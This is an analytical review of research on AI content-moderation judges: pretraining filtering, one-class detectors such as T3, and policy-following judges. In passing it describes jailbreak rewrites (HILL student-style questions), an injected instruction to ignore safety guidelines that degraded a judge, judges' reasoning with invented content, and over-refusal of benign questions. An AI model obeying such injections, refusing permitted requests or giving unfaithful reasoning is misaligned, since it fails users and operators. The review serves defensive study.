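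Entanglement remains a plausible explanation for the gain, but Li and colleagues measured it directly only in the tiny model. In Olmo they inferred it from the accuracy of the probes. They also did not train a comparison model on harmless forum posts. Since 4chan posts are short, informal and often about ethnic or sexual minorities, some of the gain on ToxiGen could come from more exposure to that kind of writing. The smallest dose they tried, 5%, was also far larger than the share of toxic documents in an ordinary corpus such as Llama 2's, so it is hard to tell from these results how much the ordinary amount helps a judge.

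### Removing a whole subject

These two studies suggest that a model recognises toxicity better if it has read more of it, but an experiment with medical content complicates that conclusion. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to make models ignorant of medicine, which they used as a stand-in for dangerous subjects such as bioweapons. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages and compared two ways of filtering the text.

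Document-level filtering removes every page that a classifier labels as medical. Only about half the text on those pages was medical, so this discards a lot of other text. It also lets a lot of medical text through, because most of the other pages contained at least a few medical words. Token-level filtering instead targets individual tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes. The researchers tried two versions. In loss masking, the medical tokens stay in the model's input, but the model is not trained to predict them. In removal, a placeholder replaces them in the input.

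Filtering made the models very bad at medicine. The largest model trained with token removal was no better at predicting medical text than an ordinary model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computing power. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

The models could still tell medical text from other text. Rathi and Radford fitted linear probes to classify tokens as medical or not, and found that probes on the filtered models were only slightly less accurate than those on an unfiltered model. For token-filtered models, this gap shrank as the models grew.

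They then taught the largest models to refuse health questions while still answering ordinary ones, and tested them on new questions of both kinds. The model with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. The model with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one. The model with document filtering did badly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. (When the researchers trained the models to give a single refusal signal instead of a sentence, the document-filtered model rarely refused ordinary questions, but token removal still worked best.)

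The model trained on the least medical text was the best at refusing to discuss medicine. Rathi and Radford suggest that it had learned to separate words it had trained on from words it had not. After token removal, a word like "thrombosis" is almost completely new to the model and therefore easy to detect. A document filter leaves scattered medical words in the remaining pages, which may make such words harder to distinguish from the rest.

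This trick has a limit. Someone who knows no Hungarian can easily pick the Hungarian letters out of a pile of English ones, but cannot say which of them is a threat. When Rathi and Radford fitted probes to tell neurology articles from infectious disease articles, the token-filtered models did much worse than both the unfiltered and the document-filtered ones. They ran this test only on models of 61 million parameters, so they do not know whether the deficit shrinks with scale, as it did in the simpler test.

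### Recognising a subject and judging harm

Moderation usually requires the harder kind of distinction. A judge with a policy on poisons has to pass a question about storing bleach safely and flag one about putting it in somebody's drink. Both are about a dangerous substance, so a judge that reacts only to the subject will flag both or pass both. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) trains a classifier to make this distinction by labelling web pages as safe, topical (about the subject without being harmful) or toxic in each of five categories of harm. Even after training on 253,000 labelled pages, the classifier reached an F1 of only 0.85, which the paper attributes partly to the need to understand a text's intent.

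Toxicity is also much harder to remove from a corpus than medicine. Medical writing has its own vocabulary, so a filter can identify and remove most of it. A sentence such as "people like you should go back where you came from" contains only ordinary words, which remain in the corpus after any filtering. Nothing in the sentence is unfamiliar even to a model that was never trained on one like it, so the model gets no warning signal. Rathi and Radford give essentially this explanation for why their results differ from earlier results on toxicity.

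Model size cannot explain the difference. Rathi and Radford's largest model, at 1.8 billion parameters, was only slightly larger than the 1.5-billion-parameter models whose DynaHate scores fell sharply. Size does limit how far the toxicity results apply to current judges, which may be built on models hundreds of times larger. A larger model might need fewer toxic examples to learn the concept, or might work it out from news reports, court judgments and novels. The shrinking medical deficit makes this plausible, but that result comes from the easier task.

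In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained larger models, with 6.9 billion parameters, on text from which they had filtered biology that could help someone make a weapon. They did not test whether the models could recognise dangerous biology. They noticed that filtering seemed to remove knowledge reliably, whereas removing toxic text did not reliably make models safer. They suggested that this is because precise facts come from a small number of documents, so a model that misses those documents does not learn them, while tendencies such as being toxic or going along with a harmful request do not depend on precise facts and can be picked up from almost anywhere.

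If they are right, filtering should affect a judge differently depending on the kind of harm. A model can recognise a threat with a general grasp of language and people, which it can get from many sources. But it needs specific knowledge to recognise that a laboratory protocol would make a virus more dangerous, and without that knowledge it may mistake the protocol for an ordinary one. Such a judge could still flag the text for being about virology, but it would then flag the work of legitimate virologists too.

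Fine-tuning may be a slow way to restore that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted attempts to retrain them on the missing biology with up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. Llama Guard's entire dataset had about 14,000 pairs of prompt and response, or about 14 million tokens even at 1,000 tokens per pair. Supplying the facts along with the text to be judged looks more promising, because the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in their prompt. The study did not test whether they could use it to judge other texts.

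### Reading about harm instead

A model can also learn about harm from texts that are not harmful, such as a history of lynching or an article on how fraudsters choose their victims. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of such texts with those of simple filtering. They scored web pages for safety and pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of those pages. They then fine-tuned all the models on the same safety data, including the dataset behind WildGuard. Finally, they fine-tuned the models on mathematics problems, because such further training often weakens a model's safeguards.

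The model pretrained on unfiltered text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests. Pretraining on only the safest pages raised compliance to 43.8%. The researchers then had another model rewrite moderately unsafe pages so that they explained the harm. For example, a page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. With these rewritten pages in the corpus, compliance fell to 33.6%. Adding conversations in which an assistant refuses harmful requests reduced it to 25.1%, and adding educational articles on why such requests are harmful reduced it further to 20.0%.

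Maini and colleagues conclude that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns does not learn how to respond to them. But their experiment measures compliance, and a model may comply with a request it could have recognised as harmful. Keeping only the safest pages also removes a lot of factual material, which may have weakened the model in other ways. Still, the results suggest that a developer who wants to keep harmful text out of pretraining should not simply delete it. Explanations of harm might give a judge much of what it needs, and they are easier to obtain and publish than harmful text. An obvious next experiment would test these same models as judges.

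None of these studies tested a judge with no exposure to harmful text. Even the strictest filter in Longpre and colleagues' study kept text that Perspective scored at 0.3 or below, which could include politely worded bigotry. Li and colleagues' model without 4chan text was still trained on C4, and some of the words closest to its toxic direction were slurs or insults. Every test of recognition also supplied labelled examples of the target content later, in fine-tuning, in the prompt or in fitting a probe. The evidence therefore shows that more exposure to toxic text can make a model better at judging it, but not that a model without any exposure would fail.

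For most developers the practical question is which base model to choose. A judge built on an ordinary model benefits from any harmful text in its pretraining data, as does a detector fitted only to safe text if it runs on an ordinary pretrained encoder. But developers increasingly filter their pretraining data for reasons unrelated to moderation. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a language model from November, describes removing content that is "not safe for work" from the pretraining data and mentions plans for more targeted filters for individual harms. Such a model could be a poor base for a judge of sexual content even if it does well on general benchmarks. A developer would first want to compare it with a less filtered model of similar size on difficult pairs of texts, such as a sex education leaflet and a piece of pornography that uses the same words.

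## Can a detector learn from safe examples alone?

A developer who cannot get harmful examples can still collect almost any number of safe ones. In one-class learning, the developer fits a model to safe text alone, and the detector flags text that differs from it. A bank can similarly query a card payment because it is unlike the customer's other purchases, even if the bank has never seen that kind of fraud. The general term for flagging inputs that differ from a model's training data is out-of-distribution detection.

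A simple detector of this kind uses an encoder, a model that turns each text into a point in a high-dimensional space and places texts with similar meanings close together. The detector then measures how far a new text lies from the average of the safe ones. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly and colleagues), which introduces the safe-text detector T3, tests this on 10,000 safe texts and 2,000 toxic ones. Ordinary distance gave an AUROC of 0.73. Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to differences in directions where safe texts vary little, raised it to 0.94.

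On harder tests, Mahalanobis distance did worse than guessing. Its AUROC was 0.27 on AdvBench, a set of bluntly worded harmful commands, and 0.22 on a similar set called MaliciousInstruct. A score below 0.5 means the harmful commands usually lay closer to the average than the safe prompts did. One AdvBench command, a request for ways to obtain and use firearms illegally, looks like thousands of ordinary instructions apart from its subject.

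A text can also be close to the average without being typical. Ganguly and colleagues plotted 10,000 safe prompts in 1,024 dimensions and found that 90% of them lay in a thin shell around the average, with hardly any close to it. T3 therefore compares a text with its neighbours rather than with the average.

### How T3 measures a text

T3 adapts a method that *Forte* (Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues, 2024) introduced for detecting unusual and machine-made images. It uses three ready-made text encoders (Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2), whose pretraining data will have included harmful text. For each encoder, T3 takes a reference set of m safe prompts, x₁ to xₘ, and a batch of n test texts, y₁ to yₙ.

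T3 draws a ball around every point, just large enough to reach the point's k-th nearest neighbour in its own set. A reference prompt's ball, B(xᵢ), depends on the other reference prompts, while a test text's ball, B(yⱼ), depends on the other texts in the batch. Balls are small where points are crowded and large where they are sparse. T3 then computes four measures for each test text, where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false:

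- **Precision** = 1[yⱼ is in B(xᵢ) for some i]
- **Density** = (1/km) × Σᵢ 1[yⱼ is in B(xᵢ)]
- **Recall** = (1/m) × Σᵢ 1[xᵢ is in B(yⱼ)]
- **Coverage** = 1[xᵢ is in B(yⱼ) for some i]

These names come from work on judging image generators. Capitalized, Precision and Recall refer to T3's measures, which are different from the usual error measures, written here in lower case.

Density counts the reference balls that contain the test text, and Precision records only whether any do. Recall counts the reference prompts inside the test text's own ball, and Coverage records only whether any are. If the test text comes from the same distribution as the reference set, it lies in k reference balls on average. A text far from all the safe reference prompts lies in no reference balls, so its Precision and Density are 0. Its Recall and Coverage are also 0 if its own ball is too small to reach a safe prompt.

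Suppose k is 1 and three safe prompts lie in a plane at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2). The first two are each other's nearest neighbours, so their balls have a radius of 1. The third is 2 away from its nearest neighbour, so its ball has a radius of 2. A new text at (0.5, 0.5) is 0.71 from each of the first two prompts and 1.58 from the third, so it lies in all three balls and its Density is 3 / (1 × 3) = 1. Another new text at (3, 3) is more than 3 away from every prompt, so it lies outside all three balls and its Density is 0.

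With three encoders, each text gets 12 numbers. To learn which values are normal, Ganguly and colleagues split about 40,000 safe prompts in half and measured one half against the other. The prompts came from Alpaca (machine-written instructions), Dolly (instructions written by a software company's staff) and OpenAssistant (conversations written by volunteers).

T3 then fits one of two standard models to the 12 numbers. A Gaussian mixture describes the safe values as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clouds, and a text is suspicious if its values are improbable under that description. A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around most of the safe values and treats a text outside it as suspicious. T3's AUROC approached 0.9 with as few as 1,000 safe prompts.

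### Where it did well and badly

The table gives results for both versions of T3 and the best AUROC among the trained guard models and commercial services in each comparison.

| Benchmark | AUROC, mixture | AUROC, one-class SVM | FPR@95, mixture | FPR@95, one-class SVM | Best trained rival, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (tweets) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 0.92 |
| Davidson (tweets) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 3.7% | 3.5% | 0.98 |
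| Civil Comments (website comments) | 0.92 | 0.97 | 20.8% | 17.2% | 0.97 |
| AdvBench (harmful commands) | 0.97 | 0.96 | 15.8% | 17.3% | 0.89 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.76 | 0.81 | 67.0% | 58.5% | 0.89 |
| BeaverTails (chatbot exchanges) | 0.73 | 0.61 | 78.5% | 87.6% | 0.85 |
| XSTest (questions worded like harmless ones) | 0.68 | 0.58 | 81.4% | 87.6% | 0.84 |

The results on tweets are excellent. On BeaverTails and XSTest, T3 was not far above guessing, and a trained guard did much better.

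Ganguly and colleagues define FPR@95 in the usual way, as the share of safe prompts wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones. However, their tables seem to give the share of harmful items missed when the detector passes 95% of safe ones. In one test with 250 safe prompts and 46 harmful ones, they report 0.0435, which is 2 out of 46 and matches no whole number out of 250. On OR-Bench, with 1,500 safe prompts and 600 toxic ones, they report 0.2217, which is 133 out of 600 and again matches no count of safe prompts. If this reading is right, T3 caught 98% of the offensive tweets in OffensEval while wrongly flagging 5% of the safe prompts. This is still a strong result, but an operator would have more than twice as many false alarms as the reported FPR@95 of 2.0% suggests.

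Under either reading, FPR@95 penalises a judge that returns only yes or no. Such a judge has one operating point, and if that point falls short of the required 95%, the judge can reach it only by treating every item alike, which gives an FPR@95 of 100%. Llama Guard 3 has that figure on all six of the paper's toxicity benchmarks, even though its AUROC on one of them, HatEval, is a respectable 0.75.

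Ganguly and colleagues also tested a version of Llama Guard 3 that uses the probabilities behind its verdict. Its FPR@95 was 49% on HatEval and 36% on HarmBench, the latter well below either version of T3. It was still 70% on OffensEval and 66% on Davidson.

The choice of baseline also exaggerates T3's advantage. The paper's headline comparison sets T3's 2.0% and 3.5% against 75.2% and 61.7% for the "best baseline", a guard model named DuoGuard. But the paper's results table lists lower figures for Perspective API, 51.7% and 10.7%. Perspective also did slightly better than T3 on Civil Comments, although Perspective's developers had worked extensively with comments from that site.

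### Separating harm from separating sources

In the toxicity tests, the safe items came from the same mixture of instruction datasets that T3 was fitted on, while the harmful items came from other sources, including tweets. Whether or not it is offensive, a tweet differs from a chatbot instruction in length, spelling, punctuation and purpose. A detector that had learned only to recognise chatbot instructions would therefore flag nearly all the tweets and get an almost perfect score.

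Prompts from different datasets are easy to tell apart. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) assembled 18 datasets of harmful and harmless prompts, including Dolly and AdvBench, and trained a classifier on a language model's internal activations to identify which dataset a prompt came from. The classifier was right 96.6% of the time. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five contained only benign ones, so recognising any of these 11 datasets was enough to label its prompts correctly.

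Fomin also trained probes to detect malicious prompts. The probes' AUROC was 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time. The probes had evidently learned something about attacks that carried over to new datasets, but part of the near-perfect score came from recognising familiar datasets. Unlike T3, Fomin's probes were trained on both safe and harmful examples, but T3's tests make it easier to score well this way, because all of their safe items come from familiar sources and none of their harmful items do.

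T3's results fit this explanation. The method did best on tweets and worst on harmful text that resembles a normal request to a chatbot. It also reached an AUROC above 0.99 on policy violations about code and human resources, where a harmless question might look just as unusual beside general-purpose prompts. In another test, Ganguly and colleagues used mathematics problems as the normal text and found that nearly every method could pick out philosophy, literature and cooking almost perfectly. These detectors respond to any large change of subject, even to something as harmless as a recipe.

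T3's results across languages are open to the same doubt. With the one-class SVM, its AUROC on toxic prompts stayed between 0.977 and 0.982 across 14 languages. Ganguly and colleagues take this as evidence that harm has a similar geometric signature in every language, but a detector that recognised the benchmark's style would score just as consistently. Distinguishing between these explanations would require testing T3 on harmless prompts in the same style, in each language.

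The most informative control would use safe and harmful items from the same source. OffensEval and Davidson both contain tweets that annotators marked as inoffensive. A researcher could run T3 on these with its threshold unchanged and count how many it flags. If it flags 98% of offensive tweets and 10% of inoffensive ones, it has learned something about offence. If it also flags 95% of the inoffensive ones, it is mostly responding to the fact that the text is a tweet. The researcher could then refit T3 on inoffensive tweets and test it on new tweets of both kinds, to see whether the method can find harm when its safe training examples come from the same source.

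The OR-Bench test comes closest to this control. OR-Bench contains a set of toxic prompts and a set of safe ones that chatbots tend to refuse by mistake, such as innocent questions on alarming subjects. Ganguly and colleagues fitted T3 on 3,500 of the safe prompts and tested it on another 1,500 and on 600 toxic ones. T3 achieved an AUROC of 0.91 with the mixture and 0.93 with the one-class SVM. This is the best evidence that T3 can detect more than a change of source, though the toxic prompts form a separate subset and may also differ in style.

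DuoGuard also reached 0.93 on OR-Bench without being fitted to it. T3's FPR@95 was 22% and 25%, against 15% for Llama Guard 3. The researchers suspect that Llama Guard's low figure reflects overfitting to OR-Bench, but they had fitted T3 itself to that dataset's safe prompts. They present these figures as a measure of over-refusal. If the figures instead count toxic prompts that the detectors missed, they don't measure over-refusal, because the share of safe prompts flagged is fixed at 5%.

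The appendix reports results on WildGuardMix, the dataset behind WildGuard. On the human-labelled test portion, T3's AUROC was 0.86 with the mixture and 0.89 with the one-class SVM, compared with 0.78 for PolyGuard. T3's FPR@95 was 38% with the mixture and 37% with the SVM. But the test counted a prompt as harmful if annotators had labelled it harmful or if it was adversarial, meaning written in the style of a jailbreak. A harmless request written as an elaborate role-play therefore counted as harmful, and flagging it improved T3's score. The safe items again came from the instruction datasets, even though WildGuardMix includes its own harmless prompts.

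Another test took both its normal and its harmful text from Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset, which contains pairs of chatbot responses in which people chose one and rejected the other. The chosen responses counted as normal and the rejected ones as harmful. T3 and every other method scored about 0.5. The test is hard because a rejected response may be only slightly worse than the chosen one and not harmful at all. Ganguly and colleagues attribute the result to the "safe" data, which includes lists of profanities, and conclude that T3 works only if a developer curates that data properly.

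The paper gives conflicting accounts of where its safe prompts came from. The main text names three sources and states that they include no harmful examples. The appendix lists four sources in equal parts, including hh-rlhf. If the appendix is right, about 10,000 of the 40,000 "safe" prompts came from a collection that the researchers describe as containing extensive toxic content.

### A score that depends on the rest of the batch

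Recall and Coverage use the ball around the test text, and the size of that ball depends on the other texts in the batch. In the earlier example of three safe prompts in the plane, the unusual text is at (3, 3). If the batch also contains a similar text at (3, 4), the nearest neighbour is 1 away, so the ball has a radius of 1, contains no safe prompts and gives a Coverage of 0. If the similar text is replaced with an ordinary one at (0.5, 0.5), the radius grows to 3.54 and the ball includes the safe prompt at (0, 2). Coverage becomes 1, as it would for a normal message, although the text at (3, 3) has not changed.

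Harmful texts are therefore easiest to detect when they are tested together with other harmful texts. The benchmark tests included up to 10,000 harmful items, and according to the researchers' slides, Ganguly and colleagues compute the measures on a mixture of normal and harmful test items. By contrast, OpenAI found self-harm content in only 0.04% of its traffic. At that rate, a batch of 1,000 messages would usually contain one such message or none.

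This may also help explain T3's success on AdvBench. A detector that measured the distance to the nearest safe prompts had an AUROC of only 0.42 there, compared with 0.97 for T3 with the mixture. AdvBench consists of short, similarly phrased commands. If they lie close together, their balls will be small and contain few safe prompts, even when safe prompts are nearby.

T3 performs much worse without the measures that depend on the batch. In an experiment in its appendix, FPR@95 on four benchmarks was between 0.1% and 1.6% with all four measures, and between 21% and 35% with only Precision and Density, which do not depend on the batch. An operator who has to judge each message as it arrives should expect a rate closer to the higher range.

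In the *Forte* paper, Ganguly and colleagues acknowledge that Recall and Coverage turn the method into a two-sample test, which compares a whole batch with the reference set. They argue that this is usually not a problem in production because incoming data mixes normal and unusual items. That is true, but the proportions of normal and unusual items matter. In *Typicality-based point OOD detection with contrastive learning*, Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry (2024) explain that methods that test for typicality can generally detect a group of unusual items but are ineffective for single ones without additional context.

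T3's theory has the same limit. Ganguly and colleagues prove that average Coverage falls whenever harmful text is distributed differently from safe text, even if the two occupy the same region. For a harmful text in a large batch of harmful texts, the chance that Coverage equals 1 is about

1 − e^(−λkr),

where λ is m/n and r is how common safe text is at that point compared with harmful text. Take k = 5 and sets of equal size, so that λ = 1. Where safe and harmful text are equally common, the chance is 99.3%. Where harmful text is twice as common, r is 0.5 and the chance is 91.8%. Over thousands of texts that difference is easy to see, but the Coverage of a single message reveals almost nothing.

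T3 is fast enough to check a chatbot's answers while the chatbot is still writing them. When the researchers built T3 into vLLM, a program for running language models, and checked the text about every 20 words in batches of 32 requests, generation took 1.5% longer for 500 prompts and 6% longer for 5,000. This test did not measure how well T3 detects harm in such small batches.

T3's headline results also seem to depend on the particular encoders used. In an experiment with larger encoders, of 4 and 8 billion parameters, its FPR@95 on the toxicity benchmarks was between 13% and 46%. On OffensEval, the one-class SVM's FPR@95 rose from 2% to about 40%. T3 still beat the other out-of-distribution methods, as Ganguly and colleagues stress.

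### What the method has to assume

A one-class detector can moderate content only if harm is unusual and if unusual text is mostly harmful. Either assumption can fail.

Someone might ask a chatbot to write a friendly email from a bank, asking customers to confirm their passwords. The request uses ordinary wording, and instruction datasets are full of friendly emails to customers. A reader can recognise the fraud only by understanding what the email is for. The AdvBench results for Mahalanobis distance suggest that such cases aren't rare, since whole sets of harmful commands looked more normal than the safe prompts did.

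The other assumption, that unusual messages are harmful, fails when somebody pastes in a knitting pattern, full of lines like "k2, p2, yo", and asks where they went wrong. Very few prompts look like this, but it is harmless. When harm is rare, most unusual messages can be harmless too. Suppose that one message in 1,000 is harmful and that 20 in 1,000 are unusual but harmless. Even if every harmful message is unusual, about 95% of the unusual messages are harmless. The people who write them will often be those whom the safe data left out, such as speakers of a minority language or workers in an uncommon trade.

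Adding a wider range of messages to the safe data would reduce false alarms but could make the detector miss more harmful messages. As the safe data becomes more varied, more harmful messages will be similar to safe ones. For example, if a developer adds survivors' accounts of abuse so that the detector stops flagging them, threats from an abuser will also look more typical.

### Harms that nobody has foreseen

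One-class detection could be useful even if a trained guard is better at catching familiar harms. Ganguly and colleagues point out that an attacker needs to find only one kind of prompt missing from a guard's training data, while the guard's developers have to keep adding to their catalogue of known attacks. A detector trained only on safe examples doesn't need this catalogue, so it may flag a new jailbreak, such as a request hidden in a cipher or a long string of nonsense, before anyone has labelled an example.

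One test of T3 used HILL, a jailbreak method that rewrites harmful commands as questions from a curious student. These prompts should be hard to detect because they are written to look innocent. T3 was fitted on only 1,250 prompts from Dolly, with no HILL prompts or other attacks among them. It had an AUROC of 0.98, and its FPR@95 probably means that only 2 of the 46 attacks got through. However, T3 may have detected a difference in source rather than harm, because all 46 attacks came from one method and the safe prompts came from Dolly. Genuine student questions phrased in the same way would be a good control.

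Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, also argue for detectors that need no harmful examples, and they measured how much performance a developer gives up by using one. One of their detectors sorts safe prompts into clusters by which concepts they activate inside a language model. It then scores a new prompt by its distance from the nearest cluster's centre, counting only concepts that are often active in safe prompts. The other learns a separate description of each cluster and scores a prompt by how badly that description fits. Across six language models, the better detector's AUROC ranged from 0.79 to 0.94. A simple probe trained on both safe and harmful examples scored between 0.97 and 0.99.

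A little harmful data shrank the gap sharply. Chen and colleagues noticed that harmful prompts tended to gather in a few of the safe clusters, so the same distance from the centre was more suspicious in some clusters than in others. When they used harmful data amounting to 1% of the total, only to adjust the scores, performance became nearly optimal. A developer who has even a handful of real harmful examples may therefore do better to use them.

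The probe's lead also applies only to harms that resemble its training examples. Fomin's probes lost eight points of AUROC on unfamiliar datasets, and they could lose more on a completely new kind of harm. Comparing T3 with ready-made guards cannot show how large that loss would be, because nobody outside the companies knows exactly which attacks were in the guards' training data. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) avoids this problem by training its own monitors on a deliberately restricted dataset, so the researchers know which failures are new to the monitors. Evaluating T3 this way, with safe and harmful items from the same sources, would test the claim about unforeseen harms much better than the published benchmarks do.

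Ganguly and colleagues suggest combining T3 with a slower model that can reason about intent. T3 would pick out unusual messages, and the reasoning model would handle those near the boundary. They tried a simple way of adding reasoning, in which a language model wrote a safety analysis that was put in front of each prompt before encoding, but the mixture's AUROC on OR-Bench fell from 0.91 to 0.86.

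A one-class detector could also send unusual messages to human annotators. Some of these would be harmful items that OpenAI's active learning would mostly miss because its early model scored them near zero. The detector could flag them without having to identify the harm. Most of the messages it sent would be harmless, such as knitting patterns, but false alarms here would only take up annotators' time, and the harmful examples would be new to the developer.

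## Can a written policy take the place of labelled examples?

A detector fitted only to safe text can flag only what is unusual, because safe text doesn't show which texts the operator wants to prohibit. The operator can specify this directly in a written policy. The judge reads the policy alongside each text and usually reasons through the rules before giving a verdict, so the operator needs no fine-tuning or harmful training examples.

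Suppose an online forum about personal finance has this rule:

> Flag any text that sets out a script for defrauding someone. Do not flag text that describes a fraud so that readers can recognise it.

A member posts: "He'll tell you your account has been hacked and get you to move your savings to a 'safe account' while he stays on the line. Hang up and ring the number on your card." The post contains most of a fraudster's script, but the last sentence makes it a warning, so the judge should pass it. If the forum's owner replaces the rule's second sentence with "Flag such text even if the writer intends it as a warning", the judge should flag the same post. A classifier that had learned the old rule from thousands of labelled posts would need new labels and retraining.

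The original rule still doesn't settle some cases. Without its last sentence, for example, the post could be a warning or a set of instructions. People who write policies often miss such gaps until somebody tries to apply the rules.

### Using disagreements to improve a policy

OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) describes a procedure for finding these gaps:

1. Policy experts write the policy, choose a small number of examples and label them. OpenAI calls this the golden set.
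2. GPT-4 reads the policy and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers.
3. The experts look at the disagreements, ask GPT-4 to explain its labels, and clarify the policy where it was ambiguous.

The experts repeat the last two steps until they are satisfied with the policy. In the fraud example, they might label the shortened post safe while GPT-4 flags it, because nothing in it tells readers to beware. They could then add a sentence on how to treat descriptions of fraud that give no advice. Disagreements can also arise because an expert misapplied the rule, in which case the label needs correcting. If GPT-4 misread a clear rule, rewriting the rule may not help.

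According to OpenAI, this cut policy development from months to hours. For large volumes of text, a developer can also fine-tune a much smaller model on GPT-4's labels. The golden set normally has to include some harmful examples, but far fewer than a conventional classifier needs.

### A model trained to apply policies

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of judges that anyone can download and run with their own policy. They are fine-tuned versions of its gpt-oss models and follow the approach of an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI began building that tool with reinforcement learning, rewarding a model for matching human experts' judgements on policy-labelling tasks. The approach therefore still used labelled examples, but a developer who writes a new policy doesn't have to collect more.

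OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares these models with two kinds of general-purpose model. In the internal test, the judge receives several policies at once, and a text counts as correct only if the judge labels it correctly under every policy. The other two tests use OpenAI's 2022 moderation dataset and ToxicChat, a set of user messages to an open-source chatbot.

| Model | Right on every policy | F1, 2022 dataset | F1, ToxicChat |
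|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The scores in the first column are low partly because the test is strict. OpenAI does not give the number of policies, but if there were ten, a judge that was right 93% of the time on each, with independent errors, would get all ten right only 48% of the time. Training the 120b model to apply policies added nearly 14 points on this test but less than 3 on the two public datasets, where an ordinary model with a written policy was already almost as good.

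OpenAI warns that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that a dedicated classifier may be worth training for more complex risks. Reasoning is also slow and uses a lot of computing power, up to 16% of the total in some of OpenAI's launches. The written reasoning can contain invented content that does not reflect the rules the model received, so a developer who edits the policy in response may change a sentence that wasn't causing the problem.

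OpenAI has since published ready-made policies for these models. *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) covers subjects such as dangerous challenges and harmful body ideals, and notes that even experienced teams often struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules. OpenAI still offers developers a trained classifier with fixed categories (*Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers*, 2026).

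### When the rules change

Editing a policy is useful only if the judge follows the edit. Dong, She and colleagues (2026), in *GMP*, tested this by asking more than 20 models to judge 2,000 texts under four sets of rules, written for comments on a news livestream, an esports chat, shopping reviews and a coding forum. Each set allowed anything it did not explicitly forbid. The shopping site banned all insults, for example, while the esports chat banned insults about gender but allowed general ones. Three language models labelled the texts, and a human expert settled the cases where all three disagreed.

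The models did worse when the rules allowed offensive language. GPT-4.1 had a precision of 0.72 on the shopping rules and 0.51 on the esports rules. Dong and colleagues suggest that models may react to offensive words instead of applying the rule.

But precision also depends on how common violations are, and they were much more common under the shopping site's rules. The kinds of content that the site banned appear more than 1,400 times in the dataset, counting a text once for each kind it contains. The kinds that the esports chat banned appear fewer than 500 times. Suppose a judge catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 35% of permitted texts. Its precision is 0.72 if 1,000 of the 2,000 texts break the rules, but only 0.39 if 400 do. GPT-4.1's lower precision on the esports rules therefore doesn't show that it followed them less well. Comparing false positive rates would be a fairer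 test.

Individual mistakes are clearer evidence that models sometimes ignore a permission. GPT-4o mini flagged a crude insult under the news rules and incorrectly explained that the rules did not permit insults. Adding two worked examples to the prompt, one of them a permitted insult, raised the average F1 of six models from 0.58 to 0.61. The largest gain, 0.07, was on the coding forum's rules.

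The study also tested whether models detect every violation in a text, using 1,400 texts and 12 categories. Of the 980 unsafe texts, 81% belonged to more than one category. Gemini-2.5-Pro had an F1 of 0.79 with all the labels pooled, but its average F1 across categories was only 0.54. Pooling gives most weight to common categories such as insults (575 examples) and little to rare ones such as drug abuse (34). The model was evidently much worse on some of the rarer categories, even though the prompt defined all of them.

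Some of those errors may be in the labels. One text accuses white Americans of dog fighting to pay for drugs. The policy defines drug abuse as encouraging, glorifying or teaching illegal drug use or trafficking, which the text does not do. The official labels still include drug abuse, so GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro all lost credit for leaving it out.

Dong and colleagues recommend turning off extended reasoning for rule-based moderation. Reasoning lowered DeepSeek-v3.1's category-averaged F1 from 0.57 to 0.47, but it raised the model's F1 on the changing rules, where following the policy mattered most, from 0.60 to 0.65. For GLM-4.5, reasoning lowered both scores.

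The researchers left out gpt-oss-20b because it gave no usable answer for more than 90% of the texts in the 12-category test, even though it was only asked to judge them. They also tried putting instructions before the text under review. When DeepSeek-v3.1 was instructed to ignore its safety guidelines, its category-averaged F1 fell to 0.42, and it wrongly flagged 28% of safe texts, up from 3%.

### When one rule depends on another

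Real policies also contain exceptions, like the one for warnings in the fraud rule. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested judges with three policies for each of 1,000 conversations. The simplest had about 16 independent rules. The next added exceptions, which can waive a rule, and conditions, which can make it stricter, for a total of about 29 rules. The hardest had about 33 rules and used fictional concepts defined in the policy, so that a judge could not rely on prior knowledge about harm. The judge had to list every broken rule, typically about six, and no others.

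The table shows how often each judge got the whole list right. In some tests the judge had the full policy, while in others it answered questions about one rule at a time and had only the relevant parts of the policy.

| Judge and method | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | With fictional concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, full policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
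| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, full policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
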